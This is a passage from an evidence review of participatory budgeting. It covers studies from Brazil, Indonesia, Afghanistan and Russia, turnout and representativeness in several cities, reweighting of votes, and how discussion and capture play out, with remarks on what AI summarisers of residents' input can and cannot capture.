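| All 3,650 areas | +3.3 points | −2 |
| All areas, separate trends by income | +3.1 points | −2 |
| Adopters and areas with similar income | +2.0 points | −1 (weak evidence) |
| Adopters and areas with similar schooling | +1.9 points | −1 (weak evidence) |
| Adopters only | +1.2 points | −1 (weak evidence) |

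The effect on spending appears in every comparison but shrinks by nearly two-thirds. The last three estimates for infant deaths pass only a lenient statistical test, one that about one in ten results would pass if there were no real effect. Gonçalves summarises her findings as a rise of 2 to 3 points and a fall of 1 to 2 deaths. The lower figures probably deserve more weight, as does the spending result compared with the health result.

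Even the strictest comparison can't rule out that a city adopted participatory budgeting just as its priorities or finances changed. Controlling for the mayor's party helps only a little, because among cities run by the same party, the adopters tended to be those that could afford new investment. Between 2001 and 2004, only 78 of the 186 municipalities with Workers' Party mayors used participatory budgeting. Gonçalves explains that the others typically had too little money for new investment or a mayor who governed in coalition with other parties.

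Touchton and Wampler raise a similar worry, that the process may have started in cities already committed to universal health care, where fewer infants were dying. They also control for fixed differences between cities and report that the result holds when they compare adopters with similar non-adopters. These methods account for lasting differences and measured ones, but not for a new mayor who arrives with plans for both clinics and assemblies.

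The larger effect after eight years needs extra care, because the cities that kept participatory budgeting for that long were a select group.

### Money that mayors can move

*Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* examines which cities kept participatory budgeting and which dropped it, using data on municipalities with more than 50,000 people over five mayoral terms from 1997 to 2016. Cities were more likely to keep it if they had more money per resident, spent a larger share of that money on investment, and kept the same mayor or party in office. The investment share did not predict which cities would adopt it. Abandoning it was common, and even re-elected mayors who had used it in their first term were more likely to drop it than to continue.

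The study's explanation is that mayors lost control of the money. Residents can decide only about spending that isn't already committed, which mostly means public works. Around 2000, a national law tightened the limits on municipal finances, while other rules required cities to spend set amounts on health and education. Municipal investment fell by 21.7% between 1998 and 2004. Cities could still pave a street that residents had chosen, but a project that required buying land or finding outside funds could easily take longer than the mayor's term. Residents who had won such projects in the assemblies were left waiting, and mayors had less to gain from holding more assemblies.

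Other scholars give a political explanation, that the Workers' Party had used participatory budgeting to build its reputation and no longer needed to after winning the presidency in 2002. Against this, the study reports that mayors of all parties gave the process up, including those with no stake in the party's strategy. That is a reasonable reply, but the statistical evidence linking funding to keeping the process is only a correlation. The model adjusts for the period but not for lasting differences between cities, so well-funded cities may have kept the process for reasons that had little to do with funding.

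The 20% figure from Wampler and Touchton may partly reflect differences between cities that kept participatory budgeting and those that dropped it. A city that reached its ninth year was probably better funded and more politically stable than one that gave up after four, and both advantages could reduce infant deaths. Their adjustments for political and economic factors may remove some of this bias, but it's hard to know how much.

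The national rules also matter when judging the size of participation's effect. According to Gonçalves, the average share of municipal spending that went to health and sanitation rose from 13% in 1990 to 23% in 2004. The average rose by these 10 points even though most municipalities in the country never held a budget assembly.

### Replacing a meeting with a vote

Randomised trials avoid the problem of cities choosing for themselves whether to adopt participatory budgeting. Two such trials, in Indonesia and Afghanistan, changed only how villages made the final choice between projects.

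In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) studied 49 Indonesian villages applying for money from a national development programme. Each village had to propose two projects, a general one and one chosen by women. In every village, small hamlet meetings produced the list of possible projects. In 32 villages, the choice was then made in the usual way, at an open meeting that included hamlet representatives. About 48 people came, from an average village population of 2,200, and most were officials or representatives of local groups. In the other 17 villages, chosen at random, all adults could vote by ballot, and an average of 807 did, or 79% of those eligible.

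For the general project, voting made almost no difference to the type of project chosen. Villages proposed a road or bridge 59% of the time after a vote and 61% after a meeting. Locations shifted somewhat towards smaller and more central hamlets. But the share of villagers who said the chosen project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher after a vote, and the share satisfied with the programme was 13 points higher. Villagers were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labour, money or food to the construction.

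Olken tested whether satisfaction rose because the vote picked projects people liked better in ways that broad categories like "road" don't capture. Most of the rise remained after he accounted for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet, and whether it was the respondent's favourite on the list. The comparison between men and women was more telling. Men could vote on the general project but not on the women's project. After a vote, both men and women were more satisfied with the general project, but only women were clearly more satisfied with the women's project, so it looks as though people valued having taken part.

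Olken can't rule out that villagers also got something in return for their votes. Villagers in the voting group were 34 percentage points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them. In one village, the head persuaded a hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to seek a road for the first hamlet later. Olken found no sign that such deals were common, but a survey could easily miss a private promise.

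He also measured satisfaction before anyone knew which proposals would get money, so the villagers were reacting to a decision that had not yet brought most of them anything. The programme later funded 12 of the 49 general projects and 11 of the 49 women's projects. The villagers' satisfaction might have faded once the other proposals went unfunded, but the study was too short to tell.

Voting shifted the women's project towards poorer hamlets, which suggests that poorer women gained influence. It also moved the types of project closer to what village leaders preferred, although the evidence for this is weaker. Olken attributes this to leaders having more control over the list of proposals in poorer hamlets. A woman there could vote for a nearby road that leaders had suggested, or for the water supply she wanted in a hamlet too far away for her to use. If he's right, opening up the final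 vote gives residents only limited influence over spending when a few people have already decided what goes on the ballot.

The second trial was larger and found a larger effect on which projects were chosen. *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) covers 250 Afghan villages that had received development grants averaging about $30,000. In every village, an elected council drew up the list of projects. Residents then chose by secret ballot in half the villages, while in the other half the council held an open meeting and made the decision itself. Before the trial, the researchers asked ordinary men, male leaders and influential women which project they wanted most.

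The meetings were well attended, with about a third of adults present, but few of them spoke. About half of the council members gave an opinion, compared with one in eight other men and one in twenty other women. The researchers' monitors judged that the council fully determined the choice in 35% of meetings. In the villages with ballots, about 60% of adults voted.

The ballot didn't significantly change which types of project villages selected, but there was little room for change, since the typical village listed five projects and selected three. It did change which project came first. In villages with meetings, the top project was the male leaders' favourite 37% of the time. The ballot lowered that share by about 15 points, and the share for influential women's favourites by about 11 points. Beath and colleagues conclude that voting limits capture by local elites.

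Their numbers support only half of that conclusion. Leaders lost influence, but ordinary men didn't measurably gain any. In villages that held a meeting, the top project was the ordinary men's favourite 33% of the time. The estimate for villages with a ballot was about 7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Ordinary women may have gained the influence that leaders lost, but nobody can check because the researchers hadn't surveyed them beforehand.

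Villagers in the voting group were more satisfied with their leaders and the local economy about a year after construction began. The effect was modest, less than a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much answers typically vary). Beath and colleagues take this as evidence that leaders had been serving themselves rather than using better knowledge of which projects would work. The published version, *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), reports that voting reduced leaders' influence over the type and location of projects. But it reports no systematic evidence that the projects chosen by vote did more good on average. If leaders had been steering money to bad projects, one would expect some improvement when they lost control.

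Beath and colleagues suggest several reasons why voting changed the Afghan projects more than the Indonesian ones. Their trial had five times as many villages, so they could detect smaller effects. Indonesian hamlets can be two kilometres apart, so villagers argue mostly about location, whereas most Afghan villages are a single settlement. Indonesian villages also receive money regularly, so leaders can trade favours from one year to the next, and these deals might lead to the same project under either procedure. All of these explanations are plausible, but neither trial can separate their effects.

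### Hands-on help in rural Russia

Both of those trials compared two ways of choosing a project. *Does Participatory Budgeting Improve Decentralized Public Service Delivery?* (Beuermann and Amelina, 2014) tested the whole yearly cycle on ordinary local budgets.

In 2006, a new Russian law gave rural settlements their own budgets and required public hearings before each budget passed. Beuermann and Amelina worked with 109 settlements in three regions. Officials in 22 of them, chosen at random, received 36 hours of training in participatory budgeting. Another 22 received the same training and two full-time consultants for a year. The consultants organised six community meetings, helped residents and officials agree on three achievable priorities, and made sure the settlement adopted a plan with targets that people could check. The remaining 65 received nothing.

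Training alone had no effect. The settlements held the hearings that the law required, but residents had no more influence than before, and spending didn't change. With consultants, residents participated more in decisions and the settlements collected more local tax. But across the three regions there was no significant effect on how well officials' priorities matched residents', what the settlements spent money on, or satisfaction with services.

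The results were very different in Penza, the one region where settlements had already governed themselves for ten years. The table shows the effects of training plus consultants there.

| Outcome in Penza | Effect of training plus consultants |
|---|---|
| Match between officials' and residents' priorities | 29% higher |
| Yearly local tax per person | $37 higher (78%) |
| Yearly spending per person on residents' top priorities | $30 higher (177%) |
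| Satisfaction with local services | 0.37 standard deviations higher |

Beuermann and Amelina conclude that participatory budgeting works where local government is already established, as it was in Penza. In the other two regions, new officials had to learn to run a settlement and a participatory process in the same year. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only nine settlements in Penza had consultants. The researchers assigned that help at random within Penza, but they picked the regions themselves, and Penza differs from the other two in many ways besides its ten years of experience. Any of those differences might explain the result.

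Residents' priorities received about $30 more per person, and the settlements collected about $37 more per person in tax, so the extra spending may have come from new revenue rather than from cuts elsewhere. Residents might be willing to pay more tax when they can see where the money goes. In Brazil, by contrast, total spending stayed the same and some services received a smaller share.

### Which ingredient did the work?

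Participatory budgeting gives officials information about what residents want. It also gives residents a chance to discuss their priorities, some power over money, and a way to check whether the government did what it promised. None of these studies separated the effects of all four, but some results help narrow down which ones mattered.

Information alone has the weakest support. The Russian settlements that received no help were already holding about six public meetings a year, and 55% of the residents surveyed there had been to at least one, so officials had plenty of opportunity to hear what people wanted. Training officials to run a participatory process didn't change what they spent. However, the training taught procedures and didn't tell officials what their own residents wanted, so it wasn't a clean test of information alone. A clear, well-organised account of residents' priorities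 might have had more influence than a series of hearings, but no trial here gave officials only such an account.

An AI summary would create that untested condition. An LLM could read every comment and give officials a better list of priorities than they would get from attending the meetings, but it couldn't make them act on the list. In the Russian trial, the consultants also brought residents and officials together, got them to agree on three priorities, and had the settlement commit to a plan. A city that used only the summary would be more like the training group than like Penza.

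The trials are limited evidence about the effects of discussion. Voters in Indonesia and Afghanistan were more satisfied than people in villages that held meetings, and Olken found that voting didn't lead villagers to talk about local development more than usual. So people can become more satisfied without more discussion. But a few people dominated the meetings in these trials, and a meeting where one woman in twenty speaks isn't a good test of deliberation.

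Power over money seems to matter most for whether the process lasts. Indonesian villagers were happier as soon as they had voted, before any money arrived. But in Porto Alegre's first years, attendance collapsed when the city couldn't build what residents had asked for, and recovered when construction began. The Brazilian study of decline fits this pattern. People may enjoy having a say for its own sake at first, but they probably wouldn't keep coming for years without results.

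The evidence on monitoring is indirect. Gonçalves found that spending on health and sanitation was associated with a larger fall in infant deaths in cities that used participatory budgeting. Residents catching waste and delay could explain this, but so could better-run cities being more likely to adopt the process. In Olken's Indonesian trial, voting made villagers about 19 percentage points more likely to know which general project their village had chosen and where it would go, and 25 points more likely to know this about the women's project. People can't check on a project they have never heard of, so voting may make monitoring easier. The trial ended before construction, so Olken couldn't see whether anyone did check.

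### From villages to cities

A city considering participatory budgeting can learn something from the villages, but the differences are large. In both voting trials, villagers chose from a short list of projects within a few kilometres of their homes. The money came from an outside grant, so they did not have to weigh a road against a teacher's salary. The Russian trial is more relevant on this point because it dealt with ordinary budgets and local taxes, but its settlements were also small.

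Turnout was also far higher than most cities achieve. When 79% of a village votes, the result can't be very far from what the whole village would have chosen from that list. In Porto Alegre, even the mayor's generous estimate put participation at 8%. The rise in satisfaction may not carry over to cities either, because Olken's results suggest that it came from taking part, and most city residents don't take part.

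The effect of voting may also depend on wealth. In the poorer Indonesian villages, people who had voted were clearly more likely to consider the chosen project fair, but in the richest villages voting had essentially no effect on this. Even those villages were poor by the standards of New York or Barcelona, so it would be risky to assume that a vote in either city would make residents much happier with the outcome.

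The Brazilian studies are a better guide for cities, but mainly for those with similar problems and similar amounts of money at stake. Around 1990, fewer than 20% of Brazilian households were connected to a public sewer, so better sanitation could prevent many infant deaths. A city where every home already has a sewer connection can't repeat that gain. According to Wampler and Touchton, Brazilian residents generally decided on 5% to 15% of the municipal budget. Many cities now put a much smaller share to a vote. If residents control 1% of the budget, their votes can't directly move 3% of it to sanitation, though officials might still learn from the results and change the rest of the budget themselves.

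## Turnout records and surveys: whose preferences are counted

In most large cities with published figures, fewer than one resident in ten votes on the participatory budget. Voting records show how many people took part, and surveys show roughly who they were. To learn whether low turnout changes what a city funds, researchers also need to know what nonvoters would have chosen, and there is much less evidence about that.

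### How many people vote

The table compares the number of voters in six places with each place's population. The voter counts for Toulouse and the Polish cities of Warsaw and Wrocław come from Zambrano and colleagues. Those for New York come from the NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Winning Ideas* (2026), and those for the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul come from *Does Online Voting Change the Outcome* (Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg, 2017).

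| Vote | Voters | People living there | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toulouse, 2024 | 7,260 | 493,000 | 1.5% |
| New York citywide, 2026 | 134,418 | about 7 million adults | under 2% |
| Barcelona, 2025 | 48,796 | 1.6 million | 3% |
| Warsaw citywide, 2024 | 75,255 | 1.8 million | 4% |
| Wrocław citywide, 2018 | 53,801 | 639,000 | 8% |
| Rio Grande do Sul, 2014 | 1,315,593 | 8.6 million of voting age | 15% |

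These shares are approximate. The populations of the European cities include children too young to vote, so turnout among eligible residents was a little higher. New York lets anyone aged 11 or over vote, so counting its teenagers would lower its share slightly. The Polish figures leave out people who voted only on neighbourhood projects.

*Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting* (Doherty, Pavel and colleagues, 2023) cites studies with similar numbers, which put turnout at 1% to 3% in Spain, about the same in Chicago's wards, and under 2% in New York over six years. About 15% of New York's adults voted in the 2021 mayoral election, a record low. Turnout can also change quickly. Toulouse had 60% more voters in 2024 than in 2022, while Warsaw's citywide vote lost 22% of its voters between 2021 and 2024, although its budget grew.

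### Who votes in New York

New York has two participatory budgeting processes. City council members have run votes in their own districts since 2011, and the Civic Engagement Commission, a city agency, runs a citywide vote called The People's Money. Neither requires voters to be adults or citizens.

The most detailed survey of the district votes covers 2014–15, when 51,362 people voted and more than 22,000 filled in a questionnaire. The Urban Justice Center's *A People's Budget* analysed a random sample of 7,420 questionnaires and found that 57% of voters were people of colour, compared with 47% of voters in local elections and 66% of the districts' residents. People of colour were therefore still under-represented, but less so than in local elections.

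People earning under $50,000 were represented almost in proportion to their numbers, at 44% of voters and 45% of residents. Immigrants were underrepresented, at 28% of voters and 38% of residents. Still, about one voter in five used a ballot in a language other than English, and 23% of voters faced a barrier to voting in regular elections, mostly because they were under 18 or not citizens.

The citywide vote in 2025 differed even more from the usual pattern, in which white and better-off people dominate. The NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Annual Report* (2025) gives the results of an optional survey that 73% of voters completed. About 30% of respondents were Black and 15% were white, in a city where about a fifth of residents are Black and a third are white. Even if the 12% who declined to give their race were all white, white people would still be underrepresented among respondents.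 The survey also found that 22% of respondents were still learning English, and 24% of all ballots were in a language other than English.

Other studies have found the opposite. According to Doherty and colleagues, Black and Hispanic residents were underrepresented among voters in Chicago, and earlier research in New York found that non-white residents were no better represented than in elections. The City of Boston's *Ideas in Action Voting Report* (2026) found that most respondents to that year's voter survey were white and in their 20s and 30s.

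One likely reason for the difference is how people cast their votes. In New York's 2026 citywide vote, 91% of voters used paper ballots, many of them at places such as libraries, schools and centres for older adults. In Boston only 9% used paper, and groups serving young people, older adults and lower-income residents had brought those voters in. The City of Boston's *Ideas in Action Evaluation of the FY26 Cycle* (2026) recommends expanding paper ballots.

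The way people hear about a vote matters too. The 2014–15 survey in New York asked voters how they had found out about it.

| How voters heard | People of colour | Earned under $50,000 | Born outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online or social media | 28% | 22% | 16% |
| A council member | 43% | 32% | 20% |
| A community group | 67% | 56% | not given |
| Someone at their door | 71% | 57% | 32% |
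| A school | 75% | not given | 40% |
| All voters | 57% | 44% | 28% |

Social media and email were among the most common ways districts advertised the meetings where residents first suggested projects, and door-knocking was the least common. Districts therefore relied heavily on a channel that, at the voting stage, reached mainly white and better-off people.

In *Testing the Participation Hypothesis*, Carlson, Reynolds and Johnson (2021) linked New York's participants to the state voter file, the official list of registered voters and the elections in which they voted. They matched participants with similar people to measure how taking part affected voting in regular elections. Taking part made people 8.4 percentage points more likely to vote, according to *How Participatory Budgeting Can Strengthen Civil Society & Political Participation*. The effect was largest for people under 30, ethnic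 minorities and residents of low-income neighbourhoods.

This result is encouraging, but it describes what happens after people take part and doesn't show whether they are typical. Someone who turns out for a vote on playgrounds may also be more civic-minded than a neighbour of the same age and voting history, in which case the true effect would be smaller. The voter file also leaves out non-citizens and younger children, two of the groups that can take part in participatory budgeting but not in elections.

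### Different voters, similar votes

Even if voters aren't typical of the population, they may want what everyone else wants. The best evidence on this comes from Rio Grande do Sul, the state around Porto Alegre, where people can vote online or in person on identical ballots. In 2014 each of its 28 regions had its own list of 10 to 20 projects, and voters could pick up to four.

Mellon and colleagues surveyed online and offline voters in Porto Alegre and found that online voters were more likely to be male, under 30 and university educated. People with a postgraduate degree were 39 percentage points more likely to vote online than people with no formal education. Online voters also had higher incomes, but this gap was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education, internet use and other differences.

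Only 13% of online voters answered the survey, and 69% of those who did said they wouldn't have voted without the online option. If they were typical, online voting raised total turnout by about 15% that year. Spada, Mellon and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the internet on participation*, estimated an 8.2% increase in an earlier vote and also found that online voting mainly brought in new people.

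Mellon and colleagues then compared the official online and in-person results for 440 projects. The two groups of voters seem to have wanted similar things, since a project's share of the in-person vote accounted for 84% of the variation in its online share. Online voters were no less supportive of projects aimed at poorer people, such as low-income housing, although only 44 projects were clearly of this kind.

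Online voting changed who voted far more than what they voted for. Mellon and colleagues conclude that more online voters of the same kind wouldn't greatly alter which projects won. A close race could still go the other way, since agreement was 84% rather than complete. In-person voters also outnumbered online voters by four to one, which limited how far the online vote could move the result.

The votes may have been so similar because most projects were uncontroversial, such as hospitals and police equipment, or because earlier public meetings had removed divisive proposals. Mellon and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that voters knew little about the projects. They found that moving a project from first to twentieth on the ballot would lower its share of the online vote by about 1.5 percentage points, and that every extra 100 characters of description added about one point.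 These effects are large when a typical project gets only 5% to 10% of the votes.

If that explanation is right, the similar votes are weaker evidence of similar preferences than they seem. Two groups that both favour the first few projects on the list will produce similar totals, even if they would disagree after reading about the projects. Better information might reveal differences that did not show in the 2014 vote.

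The study also compared online and in-person voters, but 85% of adults didn't vote. A separate automated phone survey on the day of the vote included some non-voters and suggests that in-person voters were poorer than them. Among in-person voters, 26% had incomes below 750 reais, compared with 22% of non-voters and 16% of online voters. In-person voters were also less likely than non-voters to have a degree. One reason may be that officials put polling stations in busy places such as health centres and asked passers-by to vote. But only about 2% of the people called completed the survey, so these small differences may not be real.

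Doherty and colleagues studied absent residents more directly by asking 1,446 people in Cook County, which includes Chicago, how interested they were in taking part. People with more income and education were more interested. Among people with similar income and education, Black, Latino and younger respondents were more interested than white and older ones, and Asian respondents were less interested. People who thought well of their neighbourhood's streets and parks were also more interested, even though the process is meant to fix bad ones.

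The survey then asked how respondents would spend $1 million on public spaces in their community. The table compares the least and most interested quarters of respondents.

| Mentioned | Least interested | Most interested |
|---|---|---|
| Streets and traffic | 43% | 33% |
| Parks and recreation | 29% | 22% |
| Street lighting | 20% | 18% |
| Sidewalks | 20% | 17% |
| Housing | 3% | 3% |

Only the relationship for streets and traffic was statistically significant. This suggests that a vote of interested people would fund a broadly similar mix of projects, with perhaps too little road repair. But the categories are too broad to capture most of what people argue about. As Doherty and colleagues point out, two residents who want sidewalks repaired may want different ones repaired. The question also gave streets, lighting and parks as examples, which probably made the answers more alike. Interest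 is also a poor guide to who votes, since 73% of respondents were at least somewhat interested in voting on projects, but turnout in Chicago's wards is in the low single digits.

Together, these studies suggest that uneven turnout often causes only a small bias in which broad types of project are chosen. They provide little evidence about where projects go, which is what residents who don't vote have most reason to worry about.

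### Reweighting the votes

If a city knows which groups are underrepresented, it can give their votes more weight. Pollsters do this routinely. Each person in a group gets the weight

group's share of the population / group's share of the votes.

Suppose a city has two halves, North and South, with equal populations. Of 1,000 votes, 800 come from North and 200 from South. A vote from North gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a vote from South gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Voters can approve a night bus, tennis courts or both.

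| Project | Support in North | Support in South | Unweighted support | Weighted support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night bus | 30% | 80% | 40% | 55% |
| Tennis courts | 60% | 20% | 52% | 40% |

The bus has 240 supporters in North and 160 in South, for a raw count of 400 out of 1,000. Weighting raises its support to 0.625 × 240 + 2.5 × 160 = 550 out of 1,000. If the city can afford only one project, the tennis courts win on the raw count, but the bus wins on the weighted count.

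The weighted figure is the better estimate of what the city wants only if the 200 voters from South are like the people in South who didn't vote. Suppose they aren't, because South's only polling station was at a bus depot. If just 40% of everyone in South wants the bus, and North's voters are typical, the true citywide figure is 35%. The raw count of 40% is then off by 5 points, while the weighted count is off by 20 because it gives extra weight to South's unrepresentative voters.

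Nobody can detect this error from the ballots. A city could weight votes by age and income as well as by neighbourhood, which would help if those factors explain who came to the depot, but not if the voters differed from other residents in riding the bus at night. Weighting also can't account for a group that cast no votes.

Weights also depend on knowing who voted, and the people a city most wants to count may have good reasons not to identify themselves. The share of New York's respondents who identified as Hispanic fell between the last two cycles covered by the commission's 2025 report, from 37.6% to either 28.7% (according to the report's text) or 34.3% (according to its chart). The commission suspects that fear of deportation made immigrants reluctant to answer a government survey. If Hispanic immigrants voted but didn't answer, an analyst would conclude that too few Hispanic residents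 had voted, and would give extra weight to the Hispanic voters who felt safe enough to answer.

Even with perfect data, weighting a binding vote is harder to defend than weighting a poll. In the example, a vote from South counts four times as much as one from North. A voter in North could reasonably object that she turned up to vote and people in South could have done the same. Someone in South could answer that the money belongs to the whole city and that voting was easier in North. The two may agree about every number in the table, so their disagreement is partly about values.

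### Getting more people to vote

The alternative is to change who takes part, which provides real votes from people who would otherwise be missing.

Reminders are the simplest method and have some of the best evidence. In *A Get Out The Vote (GOTV) experiment*, researchers in Rio Grande do Sul randomly chose which of 43,384 people would receive emails and text messages urging them to vote. The messages raised online voting by 4.7 percentage points, a large effect given that only about 3% of the state's adults voted online in 2014. But a city can message only people whose contact details it has, and they may already vote.

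In-person outreach can reach people whom texts do not. For its 2025 vote, New York's commission worked with 82 community partners, who hosted 122 ballot boxes and held 183 public voting events. This takes much more work than sending texts, and it gives the partners some influence over who votes, because organised groups can mobilise their own supporters.

Polling places in schools work well when the voting age is low. Of the New Yorkers who heard about the 2014–15 vote through a school, half faced a barrier to voting in regular elections. In 2025, people aged 11 to 17 made up about 18% of respondents to the citywide survey, which is probably well above their share of eligible residents. Many people would welcome this, since teenagers are affected by city spending and can't vote in elections. It is still turnout bias if teenagers' preferences differ from everyone else's, and a summary of the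 results should mention it.

New York also sets district quotas, dividing its $4 million among the five boroughs by population and poverty before anyone votes. In 2025 Brooklyn received about $37 for each vote cast there and Staten Island about $17, so higher turnout didn't earn a borough more money. But a quota doesn't correct turnout bias within a borough. If only homeowners in Brooklyn vote, they decide how to spend Brooklyn's share.

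Random selection comes closest to removing the problem, at least in theory. In early 2025 the commission used it to form assemblies that decided which projects went on the ballot. The commission chose 107 people by lottery so that each borough's group would resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity, race and education. They met six times, for 20 hours in all, and cut 437 eligible ideas to 46.

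However, the lottery drew only from the about 1,500 people who had applied. The assemblies may have had the right proportion of people without a degree, but only ones who wanted to spend 20 hours discussing the city budget. Reweighting has the same weakness, because it also relies on a few willing members of a group to represent the rest. Inviting residents at random instead of waiting for applications, and paying them for their time, would reduce the problem, but some people would still refuse.

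None of these studies compared the remedies, so it's unclear which is most cost-effective. New York used most of them at once, so the unusual diversity of its voters can't be credited to any one method. Turnout there was still under 2%.

### What an AI system needs to know about missing people

An LLM that receives only ballots or comments cannot tell how many people did not take part or how they differ from those who did. If an official asks it what residents want, it will probably describe what the participants wanted. In Toulouse, Zambrano and colleagues trained their shortlisting models on the 2022 votes, which came from 4,532 people, or less than 1% of the city.

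Before it summarises anything, such a system should therefore receive the number of participants and the number of eligible residents. It also needs information on how the city reached people and where they could vote, because a vote advertised on social media and one held in schools will attract different residents. Where the city has a survey, the system should get the results, census figures for the same groups, and the number of people who declined to answer. Finally, it should be told about any group that the rules excluded or that nobody reached, because it could otherwise easily treat that group's silence as agreement.

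This information would let the system describe the evidence accurately but wouldn't supply the missing opinions. An AI representative voting for an absent resident would have the same problem as a weighted vote, because both rely on guessing her wishes from facts about her and from what similar people have said.

For the city with two halves, a good summary would show that the tennis courts won among the 1,000 people who voted, but that the night bus would win if North and South counted equally. It would also show that only 200 people from South voted, all of them at a bus depot. The council could then ask more people in South before deciding, which would cost little compared with building the wrong project.

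## Case studies: how discussion works and who takes control

Vote totals show which projects won, but not who persuaded whom at a meeting or which ideas disappeared before the vote. Researchers and reporters have studied this by attending meetings, interviewing people and reading city documents. One well-documented case can prove that something happens, and often how, but not how common it is or what the same city would have done under other rules.

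### Talking in Porto Alegre's assemblies

In *Emergent Public Spheres*, the sociologist Baiocchi describes the assemblies he observed in two of Porto Alegre's poor districts. He found that participants regularly made room for open-ended discussion of what the public needed, although the official business was to rank demands for things like paving and sewers. This challenged a common assumption among scholars that poor city-dwellers in Latin America were unlikely to take part in democratic debate.

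Meetings went better in the district with strong networks of neighbourhood groups, where experienced activists kept conflict under control. In the district without such networks, arguments sometimes seriously disrupted assemblies. It's plausible that good discussion depended on people who had learned to run meetings elsewhere, but with only two districts to compare, the networks may not be the whole explanation.

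Experience also affected who spoke. Baiocchi reports in *Participation, Activism, and Politics* that women and people with little schooling spoke less often than others, but these gaps disappeared among those who had taken part for several years. Newcomers learned the rules and technical vocabulary mainly by attending. The gaps may have closed because practice gave quiet people confidence, or because quiet people dropped out and only the confident ones stayed.

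The political scientist Rebecca Abers, who studied the same process in the 1990s, reported that many residents first came to get something for their own street, but that some became more willing to let needier places go first after hearing about conditions in other neighbourhoods.

That would be deliberation in the full sense, but an observer can easily mistake a bargain for it. A man who came for paving and then votes for a sewer half a mile away may have decided that the sewer matters more, or he may expect its supporters to vote for his paving next year. His vote looks the same in both cases, and interviews help only if people describe their motives honestly.

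An LLM that summarises written proposals captures people's opinions from before this discussion. With a transcript, it could also record details such as who spoke and which argument came just before a group dropped a demand. The transcript would still leave out whatever happened outside the hall, such as the informal bargaining among Porto Alegre's community leaders.

### Meetings without the power

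In *Popular Democracy*, Baiocchi and Ganuza argue that the version of participatory budgeting other countries adopted left out half of what made it work in Porto Alegre. The city held open meetings, but it also changed its administration so that residents' decisions shaped the budget and officials had to answer for the results. Cities elsewhere copied the meetings, which fit almost any political programme, but mostly left their administrations unchanged. Their residents could discuss a small fund openly but gained no influence over the rest of the budget.

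Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a reasonable test of Baiocchi and Ganuza's criticism, and fits it well. Its volunteers meet weekly for months, visit sites and question city staff, so there is a lot of discussion. Until 2026, the fund they discussed was $1 million, about 0.1% of the city's budget. When the city halved the fund that year, its budget director, Taha Jennings, told the local news site Cambridge Day that the real benefit was "not so much the dollar amount of funding" as the opportunities for civic engagement.

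Still, the contrast with Porto Alegre can be exaggerated. Porto Alegre's council had no legal standing and depended on a sympathetic mayor for its power. Cambridge's modest fund is in its thirteenth cycle, not far short of the 16 years that Porto Alegre's process ran under the Workers' Party. A small fund may last partly because it threatens few interests.

If Baiocchi and Ganuza are right, AI summaries would improve the half of the process that cities have already copied. Officials would understand residents better but could still carry out their original plans.

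### Parties and organised groups

The clearest case of a party rewarding its supporters comes from Porto Alegre before participatory budgeting. Politicians there traded public works for votes, often through the leaders of neighbourhood associations. To make such a trade, a politician needed the power to decide which streets were paved. The points formula made this harder by giving each region a share of the paving that anyone could recalculate.

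Party politics remained part of the process even with the formula, because the Workers' Party ran it and, like any party that runs a popular programme, hoped to gain from it.

An AI system could help to expose favouritism of this kind by comparing where the works went with where the governing party's votes came from. The comparison would need care, because a party that builds sewers in the poor districts that support it may be rewarding its voters or simply building sewers where there are none. A summary of residents' comments would probably not reveal an exchange of works for votes, because few people write down a favour. If the governing party could write a shortlister's instructions without anyone else reading them, it would regain the discretion that the formula took away.

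Organised groups can also win by bringing out their own voters. In Boston's first participatory budgeting vote, 4,462 people took part. The Center for Economic Democracy's *The Votes Are In* reports that the Better Budget Alliance, a coalition of grassroots organisations, mobilised over 1,300 of those votes, or 29%. This count comes from the coalition's own side. The winners included rental assistance for people aged 16 to 24 and programmes for young people who were or had been in prison.

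The coalition certainly influenced the vote, but it may not have captured the process. Groups like these often tell residents about a vote when a city's own advertising misses them. Evidence of capture would have to show that the coalition's voters wanted different things from everyone else and that their votes changed the result. The totals alone aren't enough to show either.

A small group can decide a close vote. In March 2026, Cambridge's lowest-ranked winning project, basketball court upgrades costing $250,000, beat free bikes for low-income residents by 2,525 votes to 2,467 (City of Cambridge, 2026). One person who recruited 60 more voters for the bikes could have reversed that order.

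A summariser that only counts comments would make a campaign like Boston's look like spontaneous demand. If it also checked for shared wording, it could reveal the organising by reporting, for example, that 400 of 900 comments came from one template. It should not discard those comments, because people with little time or little English may rely on a template to say something they believe. Machine-written submissions make campaigns harder to detect, since one person can now produce 400 comments that share no wording.

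### How Cambridge gets from 1,300 ideas to 20

Cambridge documents its shortlisting unusually well. In the cycle that began in 2024, more than 70 volunteer residents, called delegates, worked in four committees to cut over 1,300 ideas to 20. The City of Cambridge's *Participatory Budgeting Delegate Guide* (2025) sets out the steps for the following cycle.

City staff sorted the ideas by topic and passed them to the committees. Each committee had five two-hour meetings between early October and mid-November to cut its list to between 15 and 30 ideas. The city typically receives more than 1,000 ideas, so a committee with a quarter of them would have less than two and a half minutes of meeting time for each. Delegates also split into smaller groups, did research between meetings and questioned staff at "speed consulting" sessions. The attention each idea received must have ranged from hours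 to almost none.

Delegates could compare ideas using an optional scoring system, which rated each idea from 1 to 4 on need, impact and feasibility and added up the scores. They could also count an idea as having more support if more people had proposed it, which lets organised groups influence the result before the vote as well as during it. In December each committee sent up to eight proposals to city staff and the City Manager, who had to approve a proposal before it could appear on the ballot. Their comments were due on Monday 2 February. The committees met that Wednesday to choose the finalists, and the text was due by five o'clock on Thursday.

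People could take control of this process in several ways. A few determined delegates could push their own projects through, or staff could put a discouragingly high price on a proposal they disliked. The city's documents contain no sign that anyone has done this, but they do show that officials settled one disagreement about values before the vote.

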